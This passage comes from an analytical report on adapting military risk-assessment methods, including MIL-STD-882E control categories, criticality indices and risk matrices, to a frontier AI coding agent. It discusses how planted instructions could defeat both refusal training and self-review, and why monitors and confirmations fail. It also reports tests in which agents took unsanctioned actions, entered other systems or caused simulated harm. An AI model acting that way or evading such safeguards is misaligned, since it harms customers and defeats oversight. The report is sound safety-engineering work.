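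*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why probabilistic risk assessment doesn't carry over directly from engineering to AI. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers with known failure rates, but nobody can divide a neural network into such parts. Further training or a new release changes how the network makes decisions. A capable system may also find a route to failure that nobody anticipated.

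The version for AI keeps the event sequences but replaces component failure rates with judgement. Assessors examine the system's capabilities, knowledge and access, trace how each could lead to harm, and choose a likelihood band one order of magnitude wide. A workbook combines the results into a report card. Assessors also record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice, which makes the ratings easier to check, although they still rest on judgement.

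The developer could borrow the bands for the military scale. Levels B and C each cover a factor of ten, but D covers a factor of a thousand. Smith's accidental gun firing is in D, and so is another example in the slides that is about 80 times less likely. If the developer split D into three, a tenfold improvement in the agent would at least move the agent to a different band.

Touzet and colleagues looked at five industries, including nuclear power and aviation, and found that all combine probabilities with fixed requirements for events they consider unacceptable. A developer can use such requirements now. For hazard A, one might be that the agent has no permission to change backups. An engineer can check that without estimating how often the agent would try, although nobody can yet give a similar guarantee about the model's own behaviour.

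### Numbers, letters and false precision

Numerical estimates are useful because they make disagreement visible. Two managers can both call an attack "unlikely" when one means 1 in 20 and the other 1 in 20,000. Numbers also let a developer compare safeguards. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the experts' median estimate rose to 1.25% when they assumed AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, then fell to 0.4% when they also assumed stronger safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders. If a government set a public limit on risk, developers would need a numerical estimate to compare with it.

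The case against numerical estimates is that people forget where they came from. According to Smith, a study for the Office of the Secretary of Defense found that compulsory numerical analysis could lead to wrong conclusions and a "false sense of certainty". By the time an estimate such as 1.0% reaches a board paper, its range of 0.15% to 13% has often been dropped, and it looks like a measurement. A developer that wants to release a model can also adjust a few uncheckable inputs until the estimate is low enough.

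A single letter rating can make an estimate look more precise than it is. In the example numbers, a C covers a tenfold range of probabilities, while Righetti's 90% range covers a factor of more than 80. It is better to record the estimate, its range and its source, and to list every letter that the range covers.

### Ratings for the three hazards

The ratings below use one year of public use by all customers as the exposure, which is about 365 million sessions.

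| | A: damaged data | B: unauthorised entry | C: help with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability level | A | D | C |
| Other levels the evidence allows | All lower levels except F | C or E | B or D |
| Basis | Upper bound from 6,000 clean trials | Judgement, from incidents in tests | Judgement, from one past attack and an assumed share |

Hazard A is rated A because the trials can't rule out a rate that high. The true rate may be much lower, and the developer could get a lower likelihood rating with more evidence.

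The available rates for hazard B vary widely. The 2026 tests produced about one affected organisation per 47,000 runs at Anthropic, unsanctioned action in 8% of runs at AISI, and severe harm in about 80% of Anthropic's later simulations. These rates would be D, B and A on the example scale, but none of them covers ordinary use, such as a customer fixing a website. This rating is for a break-in that kills someone. No known incident has killed anyone, but with 365 million sessions a year, calling such a break-in improbable would be rash.

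The rating for hazard C starts from NotPetya. If it was the only cyberattack of its size in the past ten years, the yearly rate is about 10%. Assuming that between 1% and 10% of such attacks would happen only because of this agent, the likelihood is 0.1% to 1% a year, which is level C. A single event is weak evidence, compatible with anything from one attack in 400 years to one every two years, and no data support the assumed share. Past attacks also can't show how many new attackers a capable agent would create. A threat analyst with access to intelligence could improve this estimate, but more testing of the agent alone would not.

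## Rating the software's control instead of its failure rate

Ordinary software often has no failure history either, because programmers generally write it for one application. A manufacturer, by contrast, can measure a valve's failure rate by running a thousand identical valves until some of them stick. Section 4.4 of the Department of Defense's MIL-STD-882E therefore states that an assessment of software risk "cannot rely solely on the risk severity and probability". Engineers instead combine the severity of the mishap with the amount of control the software has. The result determines how much analysis and testing the software needs, which the standard calls the level of rigour.

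### Five categories of control

The examples in the last column apply the Department's definitions to a coding agent.

| Control category | Definition, shortened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Autonomous | The software controls something dangerous, and nothing can detect a fault and step in before the mishap | The agent deletes files without asking |
| 2, Semi-autonomous | The software controls something dangerous, but independent safety mechanisms have time to step in | A separate monitor can halt a deletion before it takes effect |
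| 3, Redundant fault tolerant | Someone or something else must complete each command, and several independent protections cover each hazardous condition | A person confirms the deletion, and two separate programs can refuse it |
| 4, Influential | The software gives an operator safety-related information, but the operator need not act on it to avoid a mishap | The agent suggests code for a programmer to review |
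| 5, No safety impact | The software has no such control and gives no such information | The agent picks the colours of a chart |

The Department wrote these definitions for software that controls hardware. A literal reader could assign category 5 to an agent that works only with data and conclude that it needs no safety analysis. An AI developer would have to replace "hardware" with "systems and data".

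The categories reflect an increase in the software's control that a failure rate would miss. Codex only suggested code to a programmer, so it was probably in category 4. A current agent that runs its own code is in category 1, even if it makes far fewer mistakes than Codex did.

### The criticality table

Engineers look up the control category and the severity category in a table, which gives a software criticality index from 1 to 5.

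| Control category | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 4, the programme must run safety-specific tests. Index 3 requires more thorough tests and an analysis of the requirements and architecture. Index 2 adds an analysis of the design, and index 1 adds an analysis of the code. Index 5 requires nothing further once a safety engineer has confirmed that the software does not affect safety.

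The Department warns that the table "is not an assessment of risk", although it looks like the risk matrix. Index 1 means that a design needs the most work before anyone can judge it, not that the design is unacceptable. Two agents with the same permissions get the same index even if one fails a thousand times as often as the other. The mishap still needs its own risk code, and the results of the required work become evidence for that code.

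### The coding agent with and without confirmation

Suppose first that the agent in the example release acts alone, as its developer plans. It can delete records or enter another company's system within seconds, so hazards A and B are in control category 1. Hazard C is also in category 1 if an attacker has the agent carry out the attack. All three get index 1.

The developer might argue that its safety filters are independent mechanisms, which would put the agent in category 2. Hazards B and C would still have index 1, because severity 1 gives index 1 in both categories. Hazard A would have index 2, but the filters shouldn't count for that hazard, because a filter that checks for malicious commands can't determine whether the customer still needs the records.

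An agent that must wait for a person to confirm each consequential action, such as deleting data or connecting to a new system, is in category 2 if that confirmation is the only protection. Someone else completes the command, as category 3 requires, but category 3 also requires several independent protections for each hazardous condition, and one person clicking "yes" counts as a single protection.

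| Hazard | Acting alone | With confirmation | With confirmation and two independent blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: damaged data (severity 2) | Index 1 | Index 2 | Index 3 |
| B: unauthorised entry (severity 1) | Index 1 | Index 1 | Index 2 |
| C: help with an attack (severity 1) | Index 1 | Index 1 | Index 1 |

Requiring customers to confirm each consequential action would burden them but still leave Hazard B at index 1. If each of the million daily sessions contained five such actions, customers would have to confirm five million a day, and many would probably stop reading the requests.

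Confirmation does not prevent hazard C, because the person confirming is the attacker. The Department's categories assume an operator who wants to avoid the mishap. They work even less well if the attacker uses the agent only for advice and carries out the attack on another computer. The agent then counts as a source of information and is rated category 4 and index 3, although the attack could still cause $10 billion in damage.

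### Counting the barriers that remain

Appendix B of the standard gives optional guidance on assigning a risk level to a software defect. The analyst assumes that the defect has occurred and counts the independent barriers that remain between it and a catastrophic or critical mishap. A barrier can be a human action or an interlock, a device that blocks an action until some condition holds. The table applies the count to hazard A.

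| Barriers left | Risk level | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | High | The agent's command deletes the records at once |
| One | Serious | A customer must confirm the deletion |
| Two | Medium | A separate program also refuses until it has counted the records in the new copy |
| Three | Low | The storage service also keeps deleted records for 30 days |

This count suits an AI model because it doesn't require a failure rate. The analyst can assume that the agent will sooner or later issue the wrong command, and examine what happens next. But the customer's backups can't also count as a fourth barrier, because the severity rating already accounts for them. Hazard A is in severity category 2 only because the agent can't reach the backups.

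The barriers must also be independent, meaning that whatever defeats one doesn't make the others more likely to fail. If the developer trains the agent to refuse dangerous commands and also instructs it to review each plan before acting, both safeguards run on the same neural network, so a planted instruction that gets past the first will probably get past the second. Neither counts as a barrier here anyway, because a wrong command has already passed both by the time the agent issues it.

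A second copy of the model, used as a reviewer, has the same training and probably many of the same blind spots. The customer is not a fully independent check either if the confirmation screen shows only the agent's summary. If the agent has misread a copying tool's report, it will repeat the mistake in the summary, and the customer will approve the deletion because of it.

Two safeguards can protect much less if even a few of their failures share a cause. If each misses one bad command in 100 and they are independent, both will miss about one in 10,000. If a tenth of the first safeguard's misses have a cause that also defeats the second, both will miss about one in 1,000. An analyst who only counted safeguards would overlook this difference.

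Appendix B also specifies "functioning" interlocks, so someone has to check that they work. Before Anthropic's 2026 security tests, an analyst would probably have counted the test machines' isolation from the internet as a barrier, but the machines were not isolated.

### Can anyone analyse the code of a trained network?

Index 1 requires an analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code. Engineers can analyse all four for the ordinary software around a model, such as the program that passes its commands to a computer. For the network itself, they would first have to decide what each term means. The requirements could be the developer's written rules for the agent's behaviour, and the architecture could be the way the network connects to tools, filters and people. The design might be the training data and the goals that training rewarded, but reviewing those doesn't reveal what the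 network learned from them. The closest equivalent to code is the weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, which no engineer can read as instructions.

Navy engineers Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) raised the same question in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*. They thought it unlikely that anyone could complete the index 1 tasks for a machine-learning function. Exhaustive testing would not solve the problem, because they consider it impossible for some designs and impractical even for small systems.

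Code-level work normally includes modified condition/decision coverage, in which engineers test whether each condition in a program's decisions can change the outcome by itself. This suits a program with many "if" statements, but a language model performs nearly the same arithmetic on every prompt, so a few prompts could exercise almost all of its code. Engineers would get an excellent coverage score and learn nothing from it about when the agent deletes files.

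The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) is the military services' guide to the required tasks. Its code-level analysis begins with choosing which functions and modules to examine, but a neural network has no module for deleting files that an analyst could choose. Under the guide, a programme may tailor the tasks if the buyer and the developer both approve, but an AI company that sells to the public has no single buyer to ask.

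Interpretability research, which studies the computations inside trained networks, comes closest to a substitute. Researchers can find patterns of internal activity that correspond to particular concepts, and can trace parts of the route from a prompt to an answer. The 2026 classifiers, for example, used a model's internal activity to identify test prompts. This shows that the network contains the information, but not what the network does with it.

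In an ordinary program, a code analyst can find every line that deletes a file and work out every condition under which the program reaches it. If none of those conditions allows deletion before the copy is complete, the analyst can rule that mishap out for that program. Interpretability can reveal one mechanism that leads to a deletion, but the analyst would also need to know that there are no others. The interpretability research of 2025 and 2026 can therefore add evidence to an index 1 analysis, and might uncover a hazard that tests had missed, but it can't yet complete the analysis for a frontier model.

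The agent's unpredictability is another obstacle. Werner, Schumeg and colleagues, in *Measures and Metrics of ML Data and Models*, say the purpose of the level of rigour is to produce a product that is "fully deterministic". A developer can make a model give the same response to the same request by removing the randomness from its choice of words. But the agent may still respond differently when a customer rephrases the request, and customers will phrase requests in ways that nobody has tested.

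### High risk by default

If a programme leaves index 1 tasks incomplete, the Department requires it to record the software's contribution to the risk as High. The contribution is Serious for incomplete tasks at index 2, Medium at index 3 and Low at index 4. The programme manager must then document a choice between paying for the missing work and preparing a formal risk assessment so that someone can accept the risk. For a trained network at index 1, nobody can yet do the missing work, however much the programme spends, so the only option is to have someone accept the risk.

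The coding agent acting alone would therefore go into the log as High for all three hazards, including hazard B, which would otherwise be Serious based on its severity and probability rating of 1D.

There is a good case for this rule because it treats missing evidence as a risk and prevents a developer from assigning an optimistic probability letter where the analysis has a gap. But every autonomous agent built on a large network would get the same High rating if it could cause a severe enough mishap. The rating would not help anyone choose between two such agents, and it would stay the same if a developer made its agent ten times more reliable.

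The developer can change the rating by giving the model less control. With confirmation and two independent blocks, hazard B falls to index 2, which no longer requires code analysis. It still requires a design analysis, so the entry would be Serious unless the developer can justify counting a review of the training as that analysis. Counting barriers would give a rating of Low, but that optional method doesn't override the mandatory rule on incomplete tasks. The Department of the Air Force is stricter at its Arnold test centre, where a Serious software risk counts as High and needs the commander's approval.

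Much of what developers must prove is then about the blocks rather than the network. A program that blocks a deletion until it has counted the records in the copy might be a few hundred lines long, and engineers can analyse all of them. This seems to be the most useful idea in section 4.4 for an AI developer. It works only for actions that a simple program can recognise, though, and deciding whether a customer is authorised to test a particular company's defences is much harder than counting records.

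### Defence guidance on machine learning

US defence engineers have been trying to adapt the level of rigour to machine learning since at least 2021. Nagy and Sivapragasam mainly advised reducing the software's control. For a function that could cause a catastrophic mishap, they recommended aiming for control category 3, the least control they thought possible. They developed this advice using an invented system in which two robots deliver hazardous packages and an image-recognition network guides each robot over the last stretch. Handing a package to the wrong person would be a catastrophic mishap.

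Nagy (2022), in *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems*, turned the same project into questions for developers at five stages: requirements, architecture, algorithm design, coding and testing. Green counts fourteen tasks across these stages, and which ones apply depends on how much confidence the programme needs. Nagy asks whether the function needs AI at all, since ordinary code is preferable when it can do the job. The developer must also explain why a lower level of autonomy would not be enough. Most of the other questions concern training data, which Nagy calls the "Achilles heel" of anyone buying an AI system.

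Werner and colleagues, an Army and university team, propose measurements that could serve as evidence. Some describe the data, such as the share of missing values or the balance between classes. Another is a safety score that weights each kind of error by its severity, because failing to notice a person may be much worse than a false alarm. They also searched for situations that make a model fail. In a driving simulation where a network steered a car behind another one, the search found manoeuvres by the leading car that caused the follower to hit it or leave the road. Such a search can find failures more efficiently than random tests, but an unsuccessful search does not prove that the model has none.

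Other parts of the military have mostly identified what needs to change. The US Air Force's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022), a two-page airworthiness advisory, warns that neural networks and similar software typically do not meet all of the service's verification expectations. It tells programmes that they may need special architectures and should consult the service's experts early. Mutuel's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* reports that the Army's aviation and missile safety office has begun to rewrite its software safety regulation, including the criteria for control and rigour. For now, the office expects to handle only AI systems whose decisions a person can override.

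Training is somewhat further along. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *Workforce Development*, describe an online course for defence engineers that covers a criticality index for machine learning and the evidence that AI rigour tasks are complete. The course draws on guidance about machine learning and level of rigour, but the Department of Defense lists no such guidance on its public system safety page, which offers a guide to unmanned systems and a software safety handbook from 2010.

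An AI company could use only part of this work. Measures of class balance suit a network that sorts images into known types, but not a coding agent, which has no fixed list of classes. Nagy's test of whether the training data match the conditions of use requires knowing those conditions. But the requirement to justify each degree of autonomy transfers well, because the developer can meet it one permission at a time. For the example release, the developer would have to explain why the agent needs permission to delete records when it could move them to a folder that the customer empties later.

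### The same reasoning in capability thresholds

AI companies' capability thresholds also tie precautions to what a system could do. If the developer's tests show that a model has reached a set level of ability, company policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two such thresholds for biology, High and Critical. A model reaches High, the lower one, if it can help a novice create a known biological threat. The company can apply that threshold without estimating how many novices will try.

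Both methods replace a rate that nobody knows with something an analyst can check before any accident happens. This is a considerable advantage for hazard C, because the unknown rate depends on the intentions of strangers.

An engineer can read an agent's control from its list of permissions and reduce it by removing some of them. A developer can only estimate a model's capability through tests, and a poor test may miss it. Reducing capability also usually makes the product less useful. Control categories cover what the agent might do itself, but they work poorly against an attacker who only wants advice, so a developer also needs capability thresholds to cover what the agent might help someone else do.

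A higher criticality grade obliges the developer to find out more about the software, while reaching a capability threshold mainly obliges it to add protection, such as filters or tighter security. The Department's rule for incomplete work would be a useful addition to a threshold policy. Under it, a developer that had not finished testing for a dangerous ability would have to record the model as having reached the threshold.

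Neither method accounts for exposure. The coding agent gets index 1 whether it runs a thousand sessions a day or a million, and a threshold based only on ability is the same for ten customers as for ten million. The expected number of mishaps could differ a thousandfold or more between such releases. Only the probability rating can reflect that difference, though the evidence behind it is weak.

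## Combining the ratings in a risk matrix

Once a hazard has a severity category and a probability level, the analyst looks up the pair in the risk matrix. The 2012 standard has this one:

| Probability | 1, Catastrophic | 2, Critical | 3, Marginal | 4, Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B, Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C, Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
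| D, Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E, Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| F, Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

The analyst looks up a hazard's risk level in the matrix rather than calculating it. A hazard coded 2C is Serious because that is the level in row C under category 2. The Department of Defense chose the level for each cell in advance, and its choices reflect a view of what matters. For example, a mishap that could kill someone is rated at least Medium unless the programme eliminates the hazard.

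The earliest editions of the standard had no matrix. McAllister and Turner, in *Evolution of MIL-STD-882E*, trace the matrix to an appendix of the 1984 edition and the example probabilities to the 1993 edition. They say a committee chose these numbers. According to them, the committee had too few levels to make each one ten times lower than the last, so it jumped from one in a thousand to one in a million, which is why level D is so wide. The one-in-a-million figure came from munitions work, where it seemed unattainably low.

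### One test result, two risk levels

The coding agent's 6,000 clean test sessions put an upper limit on how often it could plausibly destroy a customer's data. If one loss in 100 costs several million dollars, as the log assumes, the same test result supports two different codes for hazard A.

| Exposure | Upper bound on multimillion-dollar losses | Code | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session | 5 in a million | 2D | Medium |
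| All sessions in one day | 5 losses | 2A | High |

An analyst could defend either code. According to McAllister and Turner, the numbers in the 2000 edition applied to a single item, and the 1993 edition didn't specify. The 2012 edition doesn't specify either. A manager who sees only "Medium" can't tell that a different exposure would have changed the rating to "High".

The example release uses a year of use by all customers as its exposure, which gives these levels:

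| Hazard | Code | Risk level | Levels the evidence allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: damaged data | 2A | High | High to Medium |
| B: unauthorised entry | 1D | Serious | High to Medium |
| C: help with an attack | 1C | High | High or Serious |

These levels come from the matrix alone. The separate rule on unfinished software analysis would make all three High for an agent that acts without confirmation.

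### When a smaller risk gets a higher level

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a higher level in a matrix often doesn't reflect a larger underlying quantity, although many people believe it does, as Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) points out. A simple way to check a matrix is to compare its levels with expected cost, the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. The invented hazards below use the standard's money thresholds and example probabilities.

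| Loss | Probability | Code | Risk level | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9 million | 9 in 10,000 | 2D | Medium | $8,100 |
| $100,000 | 1 in 100 | 3B | Serious | $1,000 |
| $10 million | 1 in a million | 1D | Serious | $10 |
| $100 billion | 9 in 10,000 | 1D | Serious | $90 million |

The $9 million loss has eight times the expected cost of the $100,000 loss but a lower risk level. A matrix doesn't have to follow expected cost exactly, since people may reasonably worry more about large losses than the average suggests, but that would be a reason to rank the $9 million loss higher.

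The two hazards in cell 1D get the same rating even though their expected costs differ by a factor of nine million. Cox calls this range compression. It is especially bad for AI companies because most of the hazards in their safety policies belong in category 1. Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than one in ten.

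The standard's matrix does separate High hazards from Low ones. With the same thresholds, every High hazard has an expected cost of at least $10,000 and every Low hazard has one below $1,000. But Low contains only category 4 mishaps, so this separation rarely helps with a frontier model. The difficult choices are usually between hazards rated High, Serious or Medium, and the expected costs at those levels overlap.

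Frequent small losses cause a similar error. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) retells Cox's example of two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably have the highest frequency rating, so the matrix gives the larger spill the higher risk level. But the leak with the smaller spills loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the other. The coding agent's many minor data losses could add up in the same way.

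A matrix can even do worse than choosing at random. Suppose severity and frequency both run from 0 to 1, anything above 0.5 counts as high, and the two always add up to 0.75. A hazard is Medium if one of its ratings is high and Low if neither is. A hazard with severity 0.65 and frequency 0.10 is Medium, and its risk (severity times frequency) is 0.065. A hazard with 0.375 for both is Low, but its risk is about 0.14. Under these assumptions, every Medium hazard has a smaller risk than every Low one, so a manager who used the matrix to pick the larger risk from a Medium and a Low hazard would always be wrong.

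This requires severe hazards to be rarer than mild ones, which is common because people work hardest to prevent severe harm. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) looked for the problem in Canadian data on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. Severity and frequency were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81). The matrix still sorted the real infections correctly into low and medium risks, although the risks it rated low spanned a thousandfold range. An error appeared only when the researchers added invented infections based on a curve fitted to the data. They concluded that people should keep using matrices to "inform, but not drive" decisions. The result is reassuring about blood transfusions, but data on 12 infections can't show how often a matrix would mislead an AI developer.

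Cox also warns against using risk levels to allocate money. Suppose a safeguard lowers the yearly probability of a fatal mishap from 11 in 10,000 to 9 in 10,000. The code changes from 1C to 1D and the level from High to Serious. If a second, much better safeguard then lowers the probability to one in a million, the code is still 1D, so a team that wants its table to look better would buy only the first.

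### Whether two people would choose the same code

The examples so far assume that everyone agrees on the severity and probability. Cox points out that different users may give the same risk opposite ratings, and several experiments have found wide disagreement.

*Are We Objective?* (2019) asked 77 water professionals in Melbourne to rate seven fictional projects. All had done risk assessments before, and they followed their own organisation's procedure. The same project could be rated anywhere from low to extreme, depending on the rater. For one project, the middle two-thirds of the ratings ran from medium to extreme. People still disagreed within the same organisation and on familiar kinds of project. The participants were rating whole projects, so some may have been thinking of different harms. A hazard log with a specific mishap in each row should reduce that problem.

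But experts can disagree even when they rate specific events. In *Do experts agree when assessing risks?*, Karanikas and Kaspers (2016) asked ten accident investigators for the worst outcome, the most credible outcome and the risk level of 12 real events. Agreement was low to moderate. In a related study at a large European airline, they used software to weigh the judgement of 14 experienced pilots and found only four reliable enough to use as experts.

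More structure may help raters agree, although mainly those who know the subject well. Karlzén, Bengtsson and Hallberg at the Swedish Defence Research Agency divided descriptions of security threats into smaller parts before asking people to rate them. Overall, the ratings depended on the rater as much as before, but there were strong signs of better agreement among the raters with the most expertise.

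The rating form can also change people's answers. Kutej, Rass and Alexandrowicz (2025), in *Comparing Traditional and Graphical Risk Matrices*, asked healthcare staff to rate the same scenarios twice, once by choosing a cell in an ordinary matrix and once by marking a range for severity and probability. The results differed systematically, especially for probability, so a single cell evidently isn't a neutral record of what people think. The study doesn't show which version was more accurate.

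For the example release, several people could rate each hazard separately, as in a Delphi study. If one person gives hazard B a C and another gives it an E, the log should contain both letters, because an average would hide that one of them thinks the risk is High and the other Medium.

### What the separate rows leave out

The matrix gives each hazard its own level, but the person deciding on release has to accept all the hazards together. According to the international standard that Vatanpour and colleagues quote, users can't aggregate the levels. There is no rule for how many Low risks equal a Medium one.

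Suppose the log contains 100 unrelated hazards, and each has a 9 in 10,000 chance of killing someone during the year. Every row is 1D, Serious. The chance that at least one of these mishaps happens is:

1 − (1 − 0.0009)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.086

That is 8.6%, or level B, and 1B is High. A manager could read all 100 rows without finding a single High.

An analyst can also lower a rating by splitting a row. A fatal mishap with a probability of 2 in 1,000 is rated 1C, High. If it has four equally likely causes, entering each one separately at 5 in 10,000 gives four Serious rows. Separate rows may be useful because each cause may need a different mitigation, but the log should also have a row for the mishap with all its causes combined.

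Shared causes are harder to deal with. Suppose ten hazards each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of costing $50 million in a year. The expected total loss is $500,000 and the ten rows look the same, whether or not the hazards are connected. If they are independent, they will almost certainly never all happen in the same year. But if one flaw can set off all ten, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $500 million at once.

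The coding agent's failures have many potential shared causes because every session runs on the same model. A new way of planting instructions could make the agent delete one customer's files and break into another company's network on the same day. The analyst should group the rows by cause and add a row to each group for what would happen if its cause affected many customers at once.

### The case for keeping the matrix

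Defenders of the matrix say its purpose is to direct attention. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, values it because it keeps a workshop on track and starts discussions that are sometimes more useful than the rating. Talbot also accepts that people who are inexperienced, biased or have an agenda can produce misleading ratings with it. Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend matrices to AI companies for comparing and prioritising risks.

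This is a good defence if a mistake can at worst make a team discuss its hazards in the wrong order. But in the military procedure, the level also determines who must approve the risk, so a mistake could send a large risk to someone too junior.

A developer could reduce the errors by using finer cells, so that every severity category and probability level covered a factor of ten. This would mean adding steps above category 1 and splitting level D into three. If moving one step up in severity and one step down in probability left the risk level unchanged, the matrix could rank two hazards in the wrong order only when their expected costs differed by less than a factor of ten. The $100 billion loss would then rank far above the $10 million one. The $9 million and $100,000 losses would still be in the wrong order, because their expected costs differ by a factor of only eight.

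Redrawing the matrix can also introduce mistakes. A review summarised in JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, found that most of the papers it examined assigned colours inconsistently, so that some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones. No scientific method exists for choosing the ranges, and many practitioners use their company's. Finer cells need better evidence, which hazard A lacks, since its possible ratings already run from A to E.

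Krisper would replace matrices with losses estimated as ranges of numbers, much as Murray and colleagues did for cyberattacks. The result is a loss exceedance curve, which shows how likely the total loss is to exceed any given amount. This would deal with the problem of adding up rows, provided the analyst also modelled the shared causes. But someone still has to supply the ranges, which is hardest for hazard C. Cox draws a milder conclusion, that people should use matrices "with caution, and only with careful explanations of embedded judgments".

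The best argument for the matrix may be that it makes people write their judgements down. A critic can dispute a 1D by giving reasons for a 1C, but has little to dispute if the developer only says it considered the risk carefully. The researchers in Melbourne could measure the disagreement because everyone had recorded a score. But if people in a meeting can't agree on the letter, they should probably move on. Wolters Kluwer, a software and information company, argues that the time is better spent mapping possible accidents and checking that the most important controls work.

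### NVIDIA's score from 1 to 64

OpenAI's Codex analysis used a military matrix with its own decision bands, but NVIDIA has published a formula. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, give each hazard a score from 1 to 64:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

We can test the formula the same way as the matrix, by comparing two invented hazards. In one, an agent often deletes old drafts worth $100 and nobody notices. In the other, the agent helps someone start an epidemic that costs $1 trillion.

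| Component | Lowest and highest scores | Deleted draft | Epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 1, very low probability; 4, high probability | 4 | 1 |
| Duration | 0.5, transient; 2, permanent | 2 | 2 |
| Speed of onset | 0.5, gradual; 2, instantaneous | 2 | 1 |
| Detectability | 0.5, easily detectable; 2, latent | 2 | 1 |
| Predictability | 0.5, localised; 2, random | 2 | 2 |
| **Risk score** | 1 to 64 | **64** | **9** |

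If the deletion is almost certain and the epidemic has a one in a million chance, the expected cost is about $100 for the deletion and $1 million for the epidemic. The deleted draft still gets the maximum score, seven times that of the epidemic. One reason is that severity depends only on how long the harm lasts and how quickly it starts, not on the number of victims or the amount of money lost. Another is that the frequency score can change the result by at most a factor of four, while real probabilities can differ by a factor of a million.

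Krisper objects to this kind of arithmetic in general. Scores such as 1, 2 and 3 rank categories but don't establish that a 2 is twice as much as a 1, so multiplying them has no clear meaning. Krisper also asks of a similar method whether a hazard is less severe just because we can detect it. Detection reduces harm only if someone can still act on it. If the deletion became easy to detect, its NVIDIA score would fall from 64 to 40, even though the draft would still be lost.

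NVIDIA's example is a model that could spread disinformation. Its score falls from 49 to 5 after the developer blocks toxic prompts, limits the rate of requests and adds a hidden watermark to the output. But no combination of the published component scores gives 49, and the nearest is 48. The example is part of a template, so the numbers may only be illustrative. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which quotes the scheme, finds it unclear how NVIDIA arrives at the component scores.

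Simkin and colleagues say that the exact size of an individual risk provides little insight and that relative levels are far more valuable. Their argument is similar to the defence of the matrix as a way to direct attention, but the two invented hazards show that the relative levels in a matrix can be badly wrong.

NVIDIA also has a simpler first filter, which grades a model from 1 to 5 on its intended use, capabilities and autonomy, then takes the highest grade instead of multiplying ratings. A frontier model gets a 5. A developer can lower that grade by technically restricting the model to uses the developer has tested, but not by adding ordinary safeguards. The filter is a reasonable way to decide how much scrutiny a model needs, but it can't help anyone choose between two unrestricted frontier models, because both get a 5.

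Developers also need to set a cut-off before they can use a score to decide whether to release a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded 12 companies on how well they define the amount of risk they will tolerate, and all of them received less than 25%.

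## Choosing mitigations and checking that they work

The coding agent reaches this step with three ratings: 2A for damaged data, 1D for unauthorised entry and 1C for help with an attack. The Department of Defense wants a programme to eliminate each hazard if it can. Otherwise the programme must consider other measures in order of decreasing effectiveness. For hazard A, the order might look like this:

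1. **Eliminate the hazard by design.** The developer gives the agent no power to change or delete data.
2. **Alter the design to lower severity or probability.** The agent can change files in one project folder only.
3. **Add engineered features or devices.** A separate program blocks a deletion until it has found a usable copy.
4. **Add warnings.** The screen alerts the customer before a large deletion.
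5. **Add signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.** The manual tells customers to make a backup first.

Measures near the top depend less on somebody doing the right thing at the right moment.

This order comes with a rule that a programme should avoid relying on the fifth group alone for hazards in severity categories 1 and 2, which include all three of the agent's hazards. A second rule is that a hazard reaches probability level F, "eliminated", only when it is removed, not through any amount of training or warning.

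### Where AI safeguards belong in the order

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* sorts mitigations by whether they act on the data, the model, the system around it or the wider ecosystem. That helps a company divide the work, but it doesn't show which measure to prefer, so the table places the usual safeguards in the military order of preference.

| Measure | Place in the order | Reason for doubt |
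|---|---|---|
| Leaving dangerous material out of the training data | Design alteration | It looks like elimination, but people can put the knowledge back |
| Training the model to refuse | Design alteration for ordinary users, closer to a procedure against attackers | The ability stays in the model |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | Engineered feature | Some filters read the model's own internal activity, so they are only partly separate from it |
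| Limits on tools and access | Elimination if they remove the only route to the harm, otherwise design alteration | Another permission may lead to the same harm |
| Monitoring | Engineered feature if it stops the session in time, otherwise a warning | Staff may read the alert after the damage |
| Usage policies | Procedure | Attackers ignore them |

Refusal training is the hardest mitigation to classify. It resembles a design change because it changes the model's weights and works in every session without anyone having to remember a rule. But like a safety course for workers, it only makes the model less likely to use an ability it still has. If the weights are public, anyone can train the refusals away.

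The answer probably depends on the user. A customer who asks for something dangerous out of ignorance will usually accept a refusal, so for that customer refusal training does change the design. An attacker will try again, so for hazard C the developer should count refusal training as a procedure. Under the first rule, it therefore shouldn't be the only protection.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

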